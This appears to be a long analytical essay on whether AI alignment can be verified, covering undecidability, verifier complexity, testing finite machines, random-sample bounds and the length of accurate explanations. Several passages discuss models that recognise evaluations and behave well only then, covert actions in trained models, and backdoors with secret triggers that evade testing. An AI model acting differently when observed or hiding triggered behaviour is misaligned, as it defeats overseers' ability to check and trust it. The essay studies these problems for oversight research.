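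Gumbau Mezquita illustrates this with chess, which is finite but has around 10^44 positions, far too many for any computer to search. Finding out who wins with best play may well require something close to an exhaustive search. But a bishop that starts on a dark square never stands on a light one, and proving this only requires looking at how bishops move. The colour of the bishop's square is an invariant, like the set of states 1, 2 and 3 above. Whether checking safety is more like checking the bishop's colour or more like finding the winner depends on the property and the system's design, and the theorems don't settle which it is.

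### A verifier for every network

In the preprint *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, Agarwal (2026) reaches a similar trilemma without using the hierarchy of logics. Agarwal argues that a verifier can have any two of soundness, generality and tractability, but not all three. Generality here means completeness plus coverage of every possible input.

The computational part of the proof is enough to establish the trilemma. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for ReLU networks, in which each unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A verifier that was sound, complete and fast for all such networks could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Agarwal adds that transformers, the networks behind language models, can simulate any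 computer program if they have unlimited numerical precision or can write out unlimited intermediate steps, in which case Rice's theorem applies.

Agarwal's second lemma is about networks that have different weights but compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, produces such a pair. The lemma assumes that alignment can differ between the two networks. According to Agarwal, a sound verifier must treat them alike, so the lemma concludes that it will misjudge one of them. But the main theorem also assumes that alignment is a semantic property, which Agarwal defines as one that depends only on the function a network computes. No property can satisfy both assumptions, so the theorem as stated does not apply to any property.

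The evidence for the first assumption comes from the video game CoinRun, where agents trained on levels with the coin always at the end learned to run to the end instead of to the coin. Such an agent behaves like a coin-seeking one until somebody moves the coin. The two agents compute different functions, so the example supports testing on more inputs. It doesn't show that agents can differ in ways that no behaviour could reveal.

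A third lemma assumes that a fast verifier can only look at a finite sample of inputs. This is true of an overseer with black-box access, but one with white-box access can establish whether a property holds for infinitely many inputs by reading a single instruction.

The pairs of properties described as achievable also need qualification. Agarwal gets soundness and tractability by limiting inputs to a bounded range, but Katz's hardness result already holds for bounded ranges, as Agarwal's proof mentions. Verifiers that are both sound and fast usually give up completeness instead. Soundness and generality cannot be combined for the transformers to which Rice's theorem applies, however much computation is available.

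An overseer can probably do without completeness more easily than the other two conditions. Someone deciding whether to deploy one system doesn't need a method that recognises every safe system. They can refuse any system whose builders fail to show that it is safe, though this means turning away some safe ones. Agarwal accepts that a verifier can still give useful guarantees after relaxing one of the three conditions, and asks whoever issues a guarantee to state which condition was relaxed.

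The worst case is harder still for transformers. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies simplified transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other. It shows that deciding whether two of them are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows exponentially with their size in the worst case. The difficulty arises because a small transformer can represent a very large object. This reverses the plain argument from description length, since checking is hard here when the system's description is short relative to its behaviour.

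The paper nonetheless encourages researchers to try existing verification techniques on transformers, and there is precedent for using such techniques despite a bad worst case. Großmann lists checking systems against linear temporal logic, a language with words such as "always" and "eventually", among the PSPACE-complete problems, yet engineers have used such checks on hardware and software for decades. The running time of standard methods grows exponentially with the length of the formula but only linearly with the number of states. Formulas are usually short, so the main difficulty in practice is the number of states.

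### Which worst case matters

Yao proves that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, so a single bad input is enough to refute safety, but no known method always confirms it quickly. The proof takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a system that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for all 2^m inputs, and checking that is a standard coNP-complete problem.

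Yao extends the result to systems that may make occasional errors, but the proof only covers error rates below 2^−m, the rate when a single m-bit input goes wrong. Once m reaches 30, 2^−m is smaller than 10^−9, so the proof no longer covers the 10^−9 tolerance used in aviation. Four characters of ordinary text already take up 32 bits. This contradicts Yao's claim that such a tolerance is well inside the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. Deciding exactly which side of a threshold an error rate falls on remains hard for other reasons, but one can estimate the rate by random sampling, and the number of samples needed does not depend on m.

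Yao also defends the use of worst-case results, arguing that a highly capable system searches for edge cases and so turns every deployment into a worst case. This argument confuses the worst input with the worst system. A capable system, or a person attacking it, may well find the worst input, which is a good reason to demand safety on every input. But coNP-hardness concerns the worst system that somebody could give the verifier, and searching for odd inputs doesn't make a system's code harder to analyse. Yao's argument is stronger when the builder is hostile. One of the paper's constructions is a system with a back door whose trigger depends on a secret cryptographic key, so that finding it is as hard as breaking the cryptography. A sound verifier would have to answer "unknown" for such a system, and the overseer could then reject it.

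A similar result concerns the rules themselves. In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, Young (2026) asks whether an AI system can check that it has interpreted its instructions consistently. In the paper's example, the system must be helpful, be honest and protect privacy, and each of these has two possible meanings. "Helpful" could mean providing what users request or serving their best interests, "honest" could mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" could mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. Some combinations conflict. For instance, a system that provides whatever users request needs the conversation history, so it can't also refuse to record conversations. Five of the eight combinations satisfy the paper's two constraints.

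With n ambiguous terms there are 2^n combinations, and Young proves that deciding whether any of them is consistent is NP-complete. Worst-case hardness sets no minimum time for an individual case, and a computer can go through eight combinations instantly. The proof therefore doesn't support, for any particular set of rules, Young's inference that an AI system that replies quickly to a complex question of this kind can't have checked its interpretation completely. Young notes that checking a proposed interpretation is quick even for long lists of rules. The developers could look for a consistent interpretation once, before deployment, and supply it to the system as a certificate.

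### Designing a system so that the check is easy

The alternative to verifying an arbitrary system is to build one that is easy to verify. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), the preprint of the 2025 paper that Gumbau Mezquita answers, Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but argue that developers should only use designs that are sure to halt. An ordinary network with a fixed number of layers always halts. If its inputs are L bits long, one could run it on all 2^L of them and check each answer, so its alignment is decidable, although the check would usually take too long to be practical.

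They also propose a method that takes much less work. A *judge* function checks each input and output, and if the pair fails the check, the system returns a safe default answer instead. For the request filter, the judge would replace "allow" with "refuse" whenever the request begins with 111. As with the fixed first instruction in front of a GPT-3-sized model, the rule then holds whatever the network does, as long as the network halts and the judge works.

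Developers can easily lose the guarantee when they turn a language model into an agent by running it in a loop. The agent may never stop even if each answer passes the judge, and a judge that sees one answer at a time can miss harm that builds up over many steps. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop. They give 2^80 steps as an example of a tractable limit, which would take two weeks to reach on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second.

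Gumbau Mezquita replies that a guarantee would have to cover every finite configuration the system might turn into, which is a fair answer to the proposal to try all 2^L inputs. He adds that even one fixed system may be PSPACE-hard to check. Neither point affects the judge, because the proof that the combination works is the same for every network that halts and involves no search. The guarantee would fail if the system could rewrite the code that applies the judge, so the builders have to prevent that. The remaining difficulty is writing the judge, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A judge for a rule about the first three bits takes one line, but nobody knows how to write one for human values in general.

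### What verifiers handle in practice

Software engineers have verified real programs written in languages to which Rice's theorem applies. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel whose developers produced a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. Worst-case theorems about arbitrary programs did not prevent this proof. The developers wrote the kernel with the proof in mind and avoided features of C that would have made it harder. Even so, the original proof took about two hundred thousand lines for roughly ten thousand lines of code, and the kernel is tiny by the standards of modern AI systems.

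Trained networks are harder to check, because training doesn't select for weights that are easy to reason about. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest annual comparison of verification tools. Eleven teams entered, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A typical task is to determine whether changing the pixels of one image, each within a set limit, can alter the network's classification. The tasks in each benchmark may take at most six hours in total, so a benchmark with 100 tasks allows 3.6 minutes for each.

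The scoring strongly favours soundness, since a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again when its bounds on the network's outputs are too loose to settle the question. This can still take exponential time, but the tool only has to handle the networks it is given.

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million weights, is among the largest networks in the benchmarks. The benchmarks also include a vision transformer and the far smaller ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The verifier α,β-CROWN was entered in every benchmark. Size is one difficulty with language models, since a model with ten billion weights is about seventy times the size of VGG-16. Coverage is another, because a proof about one image and its close neighbours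 applies to only a tiny part of the inputs the network could receive.

*No Soundness in the Real World* showed that proofs about idealised arithmetic can fail for deployed networks, which round their numbers. The competition has a similar problem when a tool reports a counterexample that only just violates a property. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so the organisers might have to count both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it as correct. In 2026 they ran every reported counterexample in one fixed software environment. A counterexample that fell short of a violation by up to 10^−4 in the output still earned full points but no longer counted against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in such borderline cases still depends on the implementation.

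In 2026 the competition's organisers also extended its specification language to express nonlinear conditions and properties involving several networks, for example that two networks always agree. Every specification is still a condition on a network's numerical inputs and outputs. Nobody has found a way to write "gives no dangerous advice" in that form, and until somebody does, a faster verifier will not help to check it.

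## What a finite number of tests can establish

A tester can put questions to a model and have people judge whether the answers give dangerous advice, without having to write "gives no dangerous advice" in a formal language. But the tester sees only the answers to those questions, and has to infer from them how the model will answer all the others.

### Identifying an unknown machine

In 1956 Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. His machines have a finite number of internal states, and each input can move the machine from one state to another. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and pushing the bar lets a person through only if the turnstile is unlocked.

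No finite experiment can identify a finite-state machine if the experimenter knows no upper limit on its number of states. If the longest test has N inputs, another machine could use extra states to count inputs, behave identically to the first machine for N inputs and then behave differently. For example, a turnstile could count pushes, work for the first thousand and jam on the next.

An experimenter can identify a machine by testing it if its number of states is limited and the experimenter can restart it. If two machines have r states between them, their states can be grouped so that no single input distinguishes states in the same group. These groups can then be split so that no sequence of two inputs does, and so on with longer sequences. Once a round splits no group, no later round will. There are never more than r groups, so the splitting ends after at most r − 1 rounds. If the machines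 differ at all, they therefore differ on some sequence of at most r − 1 inputs, and trying every sequence of that length will reveal the difference.

*Conformance testing* checks whether a machine behaves like a specified one. The usual guarantee is that the tests will detect any faulty machine with at most m states, but the number of tests needed grows exponentially in m − n, where n is the number of states in the specification (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024, *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*).

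Suppose the specification is a request filter that refuses every request beginning 111 and allows the rest. This filter has no memory, so it has one state. A faulty version might start allowing everything after it receives three particular requests in a row. It needs only three extra states to track how much of the sequence has arrived, and about 60 extra bits to describe the sequence. But there are 2^60 possible sequences of three requests, and trying them all at a billion requests per second would take at least 36 years. The search would take about 18 minutes for a sequence of two requests and about 38 million years for a sequence of four.

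Machines like this are called combination locks, and Moore already used them as an example. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing*, Vaandrager and Melse's slides on the same work, puts the practical limit at two or three extra states. Real faults can easily add more than that, since one extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. A language model's number of states is limited, but its output can depend on everything said so far in the conversation, so the limit is far too high to be useful.

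Vaandrager and Melse propose limiting the depth of the faults instead. They assume that a tester can reach every state of the faulty machine by following a known scenario and then giving at most k more inputs. For the filter, k = 2 allows machines with more than a trillion states but excludes the four-state combination lock, because its last state takes three requests to reach. They prove that two established methods of generating tests cover these much larger classes of machines, though three other methods don't always. So a fault can be easy to find in an enormous machine and practically impossible to find in a tiny one, depending on how long a sequence triggers it.

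Most machines are much easier to test than combination locks. According to *Automata, experiments with*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, no algorithm can identify every machine with an unknown number of states, but a large share of them can be identified. The entry also gives a formula for how many inputs are needed to tell which of two states a machine started in. For almost all machines with a million states and binary inputs and outputs, eight inputs are enough, whereas the worst case takes 999,999. However, "almost all" refers to machines picked at random, which excludes a machine designed to hide a fault or one produced by a training process that rewards passing the tests.

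### Tests that the builder knows in advance

Gumbau Mezquita proves similar results for arbitrary programs and a verifier with a fixed observation window. If the window doesn't cover every input, changing a safe system's output on a single input outside it can make the system unsafe without the verifier detecting the change.

He then lets both the system and the tests change over time. Suppose the tester checks inputs 0 to t at stage t. A system that updates itself at each stage to answer correctly up to t and wrongly above t will pass every test but always be unsafe. His general theorem is that something similar can happen to any verifier that checks a finite window and approves whenever everything in it is correct.

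These proofs fix the window first and then construct a system around it. A tester can avoid this by choosing inputs at random after the system is finished. The system in the last paragraph fails on every input above t, so one random test from that region would expose it. A filter that wrongly allows only one of the 131,072 forbidden requests is much harder to catch, but random tests can still help estimate how often it fails.

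Gumbau Mezquita uses the growing test set to criticise a scheme in which developers certify a system with 99.9 per cent confidence, let it change once, and certify it again. The criticism works if the developers reuse a predictable list of tests, but not if they draw a fresh random sample for every version, though each new sample takes further work. He accepts that his theorems can't settle whether a particular deployed system will ever fail in this way, which he calls an empirical question.

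### Many rules that fit the same evidence

The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) draws a stronger conclusion in the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He argues that finite evidence can never show that a language model has learned the right goal. He compares a rule of telling humans the truth with a rule of telling them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lying. Both rules fitted all the evidence available when the article appeared in January 2025, and Arvan says that no research could tell them apart until it was too late.

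That date has passed without such a takeover, but anyone can restate the rule with a later date, and infinitely many versions will always remain. Nelson Goodman posed a similar puzzle in the mid-twentieth century. Every emerald examined so far is green, but each is also "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise.

This is a general problem with learning from experience. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that the evidence for gravity also fits theories in which gravity stops working in 2027 or any later year. People dismiss these theories because a law with no stopping date is simpler. The questioner doubts that the same reasoning is safe for language models, since training can have complex and unintended effects. Seth Herd replies that permanent alignment is impossible in the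 limit, as permanent anything probably is, but that failure could take far longer than the universe will last. It is then more useful to ask how likely a failure is over a given period than whether one is conceivable.

Whether simplicity is a good guide to a trained model depends on which functions training tends to produce. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* considers a network that Caballero and colleagues trained on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems, and almost every function that gets the 992 right gets most of the others wrong. If training had picked at random from the functions that get the 992 right, the network would almost certainly have failed on new problems, but it learned to solve them.

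So one would have to count the settings of the weights that training is likely to reach, not just the rules that fit the evidence, and nobody knows how to do that well. But the addition network doesn't show that training finds the intended rule either, because its new problems resembled the old ones. The CoinRun agents also coped with new levels, even though they had learned to run to the end rather than to get the coin.

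Some of the alternatives are also more plausible than others. A rule with an arbitrary date takes extra bits to describe and does no better in training, so there is little reason to expect a model to learn it. But the rule "behave well when somebody is checking" is not much longer than "behave well" and may score just as highly. I think this is the version of Arvan's argument to worry about, because a preference for simple rules does little to rule it out.

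Arvan proposes keeping AI systems in line as societies do with people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But relying on deterrence requires predicting how a system will respond to it, and the evidence for that prediction is also finite. If finite evidence is too weak to support any conclusion about an AI system's future behaviour, it is too weak to support that prediction.

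### Covering every input by reading the code

Gumbau Mezquita claims that any verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only a bounded part of a system's behaviour, and that his results about windows therefore apply to every such verifier. He overlooks verifiers that read the code instead of running it, as does Agarwal, who makes a similar assumption.

A type checker can establish facts about infinitely many inputs by reading each line of a program once, before anyone runs it. It works out what kind of value each expression can produce. If every branch of a function returns the sum of two whole numbers, for example, the function can only return a whole number, whatever the input.

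A commenter in the LessWrong discussion gives the example of the programming language Rust. Programmers used to rely heavily on testing to find places where a program uses a piece of memory after releasing it. Rust's compiler includes a "borrow checker", which tracks who may use each piece of memory and rejects any program that might make this mistake. It also rejects some correct programs because it can't follow why they are correct, so it is sound but incomplete. (Programmers can bypass some of the checks in code that they mark as unsafe.)

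The commenter also mentions the fault in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor, which led to a $475 million recall in 1994. Two 64-bit numbers can form 2^128 pairs, so testing every division at a billion per second would take around 10^22 years. Intel turned to formal verification, and the commenter says the company has since avoided another major recall over a design mistake.

These successes depend on an exact definition of the property, such as what division means or when a program has released its memory. They can also take a long time. The commenter traces Rust's checker to a 1987 paper and says Rust has been a realistic choice for most projects for only about ten years. The commenter doesn't claim that a similar tool would align a superhuman AI system.

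A verifier can also cover infinitely many inputs to a neural network with finitely many checks. In a ReLU network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and for any fixed combination of on and off units, the output is a linear function of the input. A network with 20 units has at most 2^20 combinations, or about a million. The verifier can cover every input by checking a linear condition on the whole region of inputs that produces each combination. Agarwal uses this procedure to show that a verifier can be both sound and general if it doesn't also have to be fast. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so a large network may have too many to check.

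### Random tests of the request filter

Certainty about a filter with no memory takes 131,072 black-box tests, but random testing gives a weaker guarantee for much less work.

Suppose the filter wrongly allows a fraction p of the forbidden requests, and the tester draws n of them at random, with repeats allowed. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 per cent, the chance of passing 299 tests is just under 5 per cent. So if the filter passes 299 random tests, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01 per cent, the tester needs the filter to pass 29,956 tests. As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed is about three divided by the failure rate the tester wants to rule out.

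The "95 per cent" describes how reliable the method is. A filter that fails on at least 1 per cent of forbidden requests would pass this test less than one time in twenty. The chance that this particular filter is below the 1 per cent limit also depends on how good the filters submitted for testing tend to be, so it need not be 95 per cent.

The size of the system doesn't affect this calculation, so 299 tests would give the same limit for a filter that reads million-bit documents, or for a language model with 10^10,000 possible inputs. An overseer who only wants to bound an average failure rate therefore needs no more tests for a complex system than for a simple one, which is a serious problem for the argument from description length.

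But a low failure rate may not be enough. A filter with a failure rate just under 0.01 per cent would still allow 13 of the 131,072 forbidden requests. To be 95 per cent confident that the filter allows none of them, the tester would have to try 124,519 different requests, nearly as many as for certainty. And if users sent a million forbidden requests a day, a failure rate of 0.01 per cent would mean about a hundred daily failures.

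The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the requests the filter will receive in use. Attackers don't choose requests at random, and if somebody finds one of the 13 bad requests and publishes it, most of the forbidden requests that arrive the next day may be copies of it. Agarwal likewise says that statistical testing gives calibrated assurance but must not be presented as a certificate, and objects to claims such as "99% aligned" when nobody has defined what the percentage measures. That definition is easy for the filter, but for a language model the tester has to decide both what counts as a failure and how often each kind of question will come up.

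### Models that recognise tests

The tests also stop resembling deployment if a model can recognise them. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Only one test in ten then gives evidence of how it behaves in use, so it takes about 3,000 passes instead of 299 to bring the limit below 1 per cent. If it recognises every test, no number of passes will help. The tester usually doesn't know the recognition rate, so can't correct for it.

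In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. A model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen evaluation as more likely to be an evaluation than a randomly chosen example of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. People and models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

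Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that it does when they trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The training cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the models' written reasoning often included statements that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore be specific to tests.

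Newer models may be better or worse at recognising tests than these were, so developers need to measure this for each model. More realistic tests, such as those based on real conversations, help, but not against a builder who has deliberately hidden something. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, a model can contain harmful behaviour that no practical amount of black-box testing will reveal.

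### What assumptions about the system can save

Testers can often use far fewer tests if they know something about how the system works. Suppose they know that the filter's answer depends only on the first ten bits of a request. Three of these bits are fixed at 111 for the forbidden requests and the other seven can vary, so testers need only 128 tests to be certain, rather than 131,072. The tests can't establish that the filter ignores the other ten bits, but somebody might be able to see this from the code even if the rest of the code is hard to follow.

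Daniel Brown and colleagues applied this idea to an agent's values in 2021 and called it *value alignment verification*. They wanted something like a driving test, in which a person asks an agent a few questions and can then be confident about how it will behave elsewhere. In the simplest version, the agent is rational and scores outcomes by adding up features, each multiplied by a weight. The tester knows the features but not the agent's weights.

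For example, suppose a household robot cares only about saving time and not breaking dishes, and its owner thinks one broken dish is as bad as 30 lost minutes. The owner asks whether the robot would break a dish to save 29 minutes, and whether it would break one to save 31. If the robot answers no to the first question and yes to the second, its exchange rate is between 29 and 31 minutes per dish, so two questions are enough to establish its trade-off to within about 3 per cent in every kitchen.

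More features mean more weights to find. If the agent can report the numerical score it gives to a situation, each score supplies one linear equation, so k suitably different situations are enough to work out k weights. Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a constant number of queries can verify alignment across an infinite set of environments. The number of queries then depends on how many weights describe the agent's values, not on how many situations it might face.

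All of this assumes that the agent's values have that form and that it answers as it would act. A robot that follows the rule in every kitchen but one gives the same two answers as a robot that always follows it. Nobody has shown that a language model's behaviour comes from a fixed list of weighted features, so for now the result is better evidence of how many tests such structure could save than of what testers can do with current models.

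More recent work makes a weaker assumption, that rare failures become more common in a regular way as the number of queries grows. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a question may produce a harmful answer only once in a million attempts, and a single test will almost certainly miss it. But a tester who can see the probability the model gives to each possible word can estimate the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear.

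In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues used these chances to forecast failures that their tests were too small to catch. They estimated the chance of a harmful answer for each query in a sample and looked at the highest values. As the sample grew, the highest value rose predictably, so they could extrapolate to many more queries. For example, if the worst query out of a thousand has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the trend might suggest that the worst out of a million has a one-in-a-hundred chance. Their forecasts worked for behaviours including power-seeking actions and help with dangerous chemical synthesis, at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

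The method works only if the small sample contains some trace of the problem. A deterministic request filter gives none, because it allows any given request with probability 0 or 1, so the highest probability in the sample stays at 0 until someone tries a request that it wrongly allows. The same applies to a model that behaves perfectly until it sees a secret phrase. Forecasting is therefore most useful for failures whose probability varies gradually from one query to the next, which may well include many accidental failures.

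## How short an accurate explanation of a model can be

Random tests can bound how often a model fails, but they don't show how it will answer a particular question it hasn't been asked. An overseer who understood the model might be able to predict the answer. Researchers in explainable AI try to provide that understanding, but Rao uses Kolmogorov complexity to argue that a short explanation of a complex model can't be accurate.

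### Explanations that replace the model

In Rao's preprint, an explanation is a function that takes the same inputs as the model, gives the same kind of answers, and is simple enough for people to understand. For example, a bank might use a decision tree with ten questions to explain a neural network that approves loans. Anyone can run the tree on the same applications as the network and count how often the two give different answers.

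An explanation counts as simple enough if its Kolmogorov complexity is at most k bits, where k represents the most that people can take in. For a model f, Rao defines the error function ε_f(k) as the smallest error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve, and the complexity function κ_f(δ) as the length of the shortest explanation with an error of at most δ. The error can be an average over likely inputs or the largest error on any input.

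The *complexity gap theorem* states that if an explanation's Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the explanation must differ from the model on at least one input. This is because if the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the program for the explanation would also compute the model, and the model would be no more complex than its explanation.

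This is correct, but it guarantees only that the explanation and the model differ on at least one input. Suppose a filter for 20-bit requests refuses every request that begins with 111 and one other, arbitrary request. The rule "refuse every request that begins with 111" is an explanation about 20 bits simpler than the filter, and it is wrong about one of the 1,048,576 possible requests.

### The trade-off between length and error

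Rao makes a much stronger claim about random tables with 2^n entries. For almost all of them, every explanation more than about n bits shorter than the table supposedly has an average error of at least 1/4. By that claim, if coin tosses had decided the filter's answers, even a million-bit explanation would get at least a quarter of them wrong.

A simple counterexample is an explanation that stores three quarters of the table exactly, which takes 786,432 bits, and for the remaining quarter always gives whichever answer is more common there. At least half of those guesses are right, so the error is at most 1/8.

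The mistake is in the last step of the proof. The chance that a given explanation matches three quarters of a random table is at most about 2^(−0.18 × 2^n), and there are up to 2^(k+1) explanations of k bits or less. The product of these two numbers is tiny only while k is below about 0.18 × 2^n, which is 189,000 bits for the filter, but Rao applies this step to values of k almost as large as 2^n.

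We can start to find the right trade-off with a filter that has only seven possible requests. Its table has seven bits, so there are 128 possible tables. If an explanation may contain one mistake, it is good enough for eight tables, namely the one it describes exactly and the seven that differ from that one in a single entry. Covering all 128 therefore takes at least 16 explanations. Hamming's error-correcting code provides 16 explanations that cover every table, so four bits are enough to specify one.

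For a table with 2^n entries and an error rate of δ, each explanation is good enough for about 2^(H(δ) × 2^n) tables, where H(δ) = δ log₂(1/δ) + (1 − δ) log₂(1/(1 − δ)) is the *binary entropy*. Dividing the number of tables by this figure gives the minimum number of explanations needed to cover them all, and shows that most random tables need an explanation of about (1 − H(δ)) × 2^n bits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* that a collection of explanations hardly larger than this minimum covers every table, so this length is also enough, apart from a small logarithmic term.

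The table below gives the approximate lengths in bits for three request filters. The first answers every request at random, the second refuses all requests that begin with 111 and answers the rest at random, and the third refuses only requests that begin with 111. The figure of 100 bits for stating the rule is a guess.

| Error allowed | Random filter | Rule, random elsewhere | Rule only |
|---|---|---|---|
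| None | 1,049,000 | 918,000 | 100 |
| 1 per cent | 964,000 | 835,000 | at most 100 |
| 10 per cent | 557,000 | 447,000 | at most 100 |
| 25 per cent | 198,000 | 126,000 | at most 100 |

The first filter needs such a long explanation because it has no pattern. The other two filters read the same requests and have tables of the same size.

Other filters can have very different trade-offs between length and accuracy. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that the trade-off curve can take almost any shape, including one with sudden jumps. If we apply one of their examples to a table the size of the filter's, explanations slightly shorter than 86,000 bits get more than a third of the entries wrong, while slightly longer ones get about a sixth wrong. A model's complexity alone therefore doesn't determine how accurate a short explanation of it can be.

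### Smooth functions with many inputs

Many models take numbers as inputs, and a small change in the input often changes the output only slightly. Rao considers functions of d numbers between 0 and 1 whose output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. One way to explain such a function is to cut the input space into small cubes and give one value for each. With L = 1 and an accuracy of δ = 0.1, this method uses 64 squares for two inputs and about a trillion cubes for ten. For a fixed number of inputs, the explanation's length grows roughly as (L/δ)^d.

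This is only an upper bound, because a shorter explanation may exist. A function that returns its first input and ignores the other nine has a one-line explanation. Rao also gives a lower bound on the error of every explanation of k bits, but that bound fails for constant functions, which a short program reproduces exactly. The proof assumes that a program of k bits can only give one value in each of about 2^k regions of the inputs, but "return the first input" produces infinitely many values. Even if the bound held, it would only require a length proportional to d, or about 33 bits for the ten-input example, ignoring constants. It therefore can't confirm that the exponential growth is unavoidable, although Rao says it does.

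Some smooth functions need exponentially long explanations. We can divide the ten-dimensional cube into 4^10 = 1,048,576 smaller cubes and toss a coin for each to decide whether the function has a bump or a dip of 0.125 in the middle. An explanation accurate to 0.1 has to correctly identify which one each cube has, so most of these functions need about a million bits, as many as the random filter does.

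Real data may fill only a small part of the input space. Rao shows that if inputs of 1,000 numbers all lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent depends on the 10 and not the 1,000. This greatly reduces the number of cubes needed, although an accuracy of 0.1 could still take something like ten billion. The explanation also only has to be accurate near the surface, and an attacker can choose inputs far from it.

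### Explaining one answer at a time

Someone whose loan application fails wants to understand that decision and perhaps what would have changed it. A *local* explanation only has to match the model near one input, so it never has to be longer than a global one. For the random filter, an explanation that covers one request and the 20 requests that differ from it by one bit takes about 21 bits, since it can list the answers. But an overseer would need nearly 50,000 such lists to cover every request, and together they would be as long as the table.

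Rao claims that a local explanation of a smooth function needs only about log(Lr/δ) bits to cover everything within a distance r. This is right if the region is so small that one value is accurate enough for all of it. For larger regions, Rao's proof splits the region into smaller ones, and Rao assumes that a program can return the right value for each without storing them. If that were possible, choosing a region that contains the whole cube would give every smooth function a very short global explanation, including the one with a million random bumps and dips.

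*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves a limit on local explanations of generative models, which explain the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers to a single question. When the relation between questions and answers is complex, a model can't both predict the answers well and have explanations that are short and completely faithful. A completely faithful explanation lets anyone compute the model's probabilities for the question. If the model gives the correct answer probability 2^−s, about s more bits are enough to pick it out. The explanation and those s bits together describe the answer, so their combined length can't be much less than the answer's complexity given the question. For example, if that complexity is 10,000 bits and s is 2,000, the explanation needs at least about 8,000 bits.

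The theorem concerns averages over many questions and matters only when the answers are long. It puts almost no limit on explanations of a single decision to allow or refuse. The paper concludes that researchers should look for useful explanations that are not completely faithful.

### Whether regulators are asking for the impossible

Rao also argues that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. Regulators would have to give up at least one of these, for example by limiting the complexity of models. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may therefore be contradictory, because it requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output.

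The proof relies on the error growing with the gap in complexity, but the theorem it cites shows only that the worst error is at least as big as the smallest possible change to one output, however large the gap. For example, a filter that reads 60-bit requests and follows the 111 rule except on a billion patternless ones has a complexity of more than 30 billion bits, yet the one-line rule is wrong about fewer than one request in a billion.

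A weaker version of the claim is true. If regulators allow every possible function, they allow random tables, most of which have no explanation that is both short and accurate. But a random table can't do anything useful, and a highly capable system can have a low Kolmogorov complexity. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, both easy to describe. AlphaZero is therefore easy to explain by Rao's measure, because the short program that trained it counts as an exact explanation. But using that program to predict a move would first require repeating thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips, and the result wouldn't show why AlphaZero chose the move.

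### Separating structure from noise

An explanation could instead describe only the patterns in a model and leave out the rest. A *two-part code* makes this exact. The first part describes a set that contains the object, and the second part gives the object's position in that set. For the filter that obeys the rule and is random elsewhere, the first part can be the rule, which takes about 100 bits. The second part then takes 917,504 bits to pick out this filter from all those that obey the rule.

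Probably no description of this filter is much shorter than that total. Putting the entire filter in the first part and leaving the second part empty gives about the same total length, but it mixes the rule with the coin tosses. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore look for the shortest first part that achieves the minimum total, which they call the *algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic*. This first part contains the structure, and the second part contains the remaining randomness.

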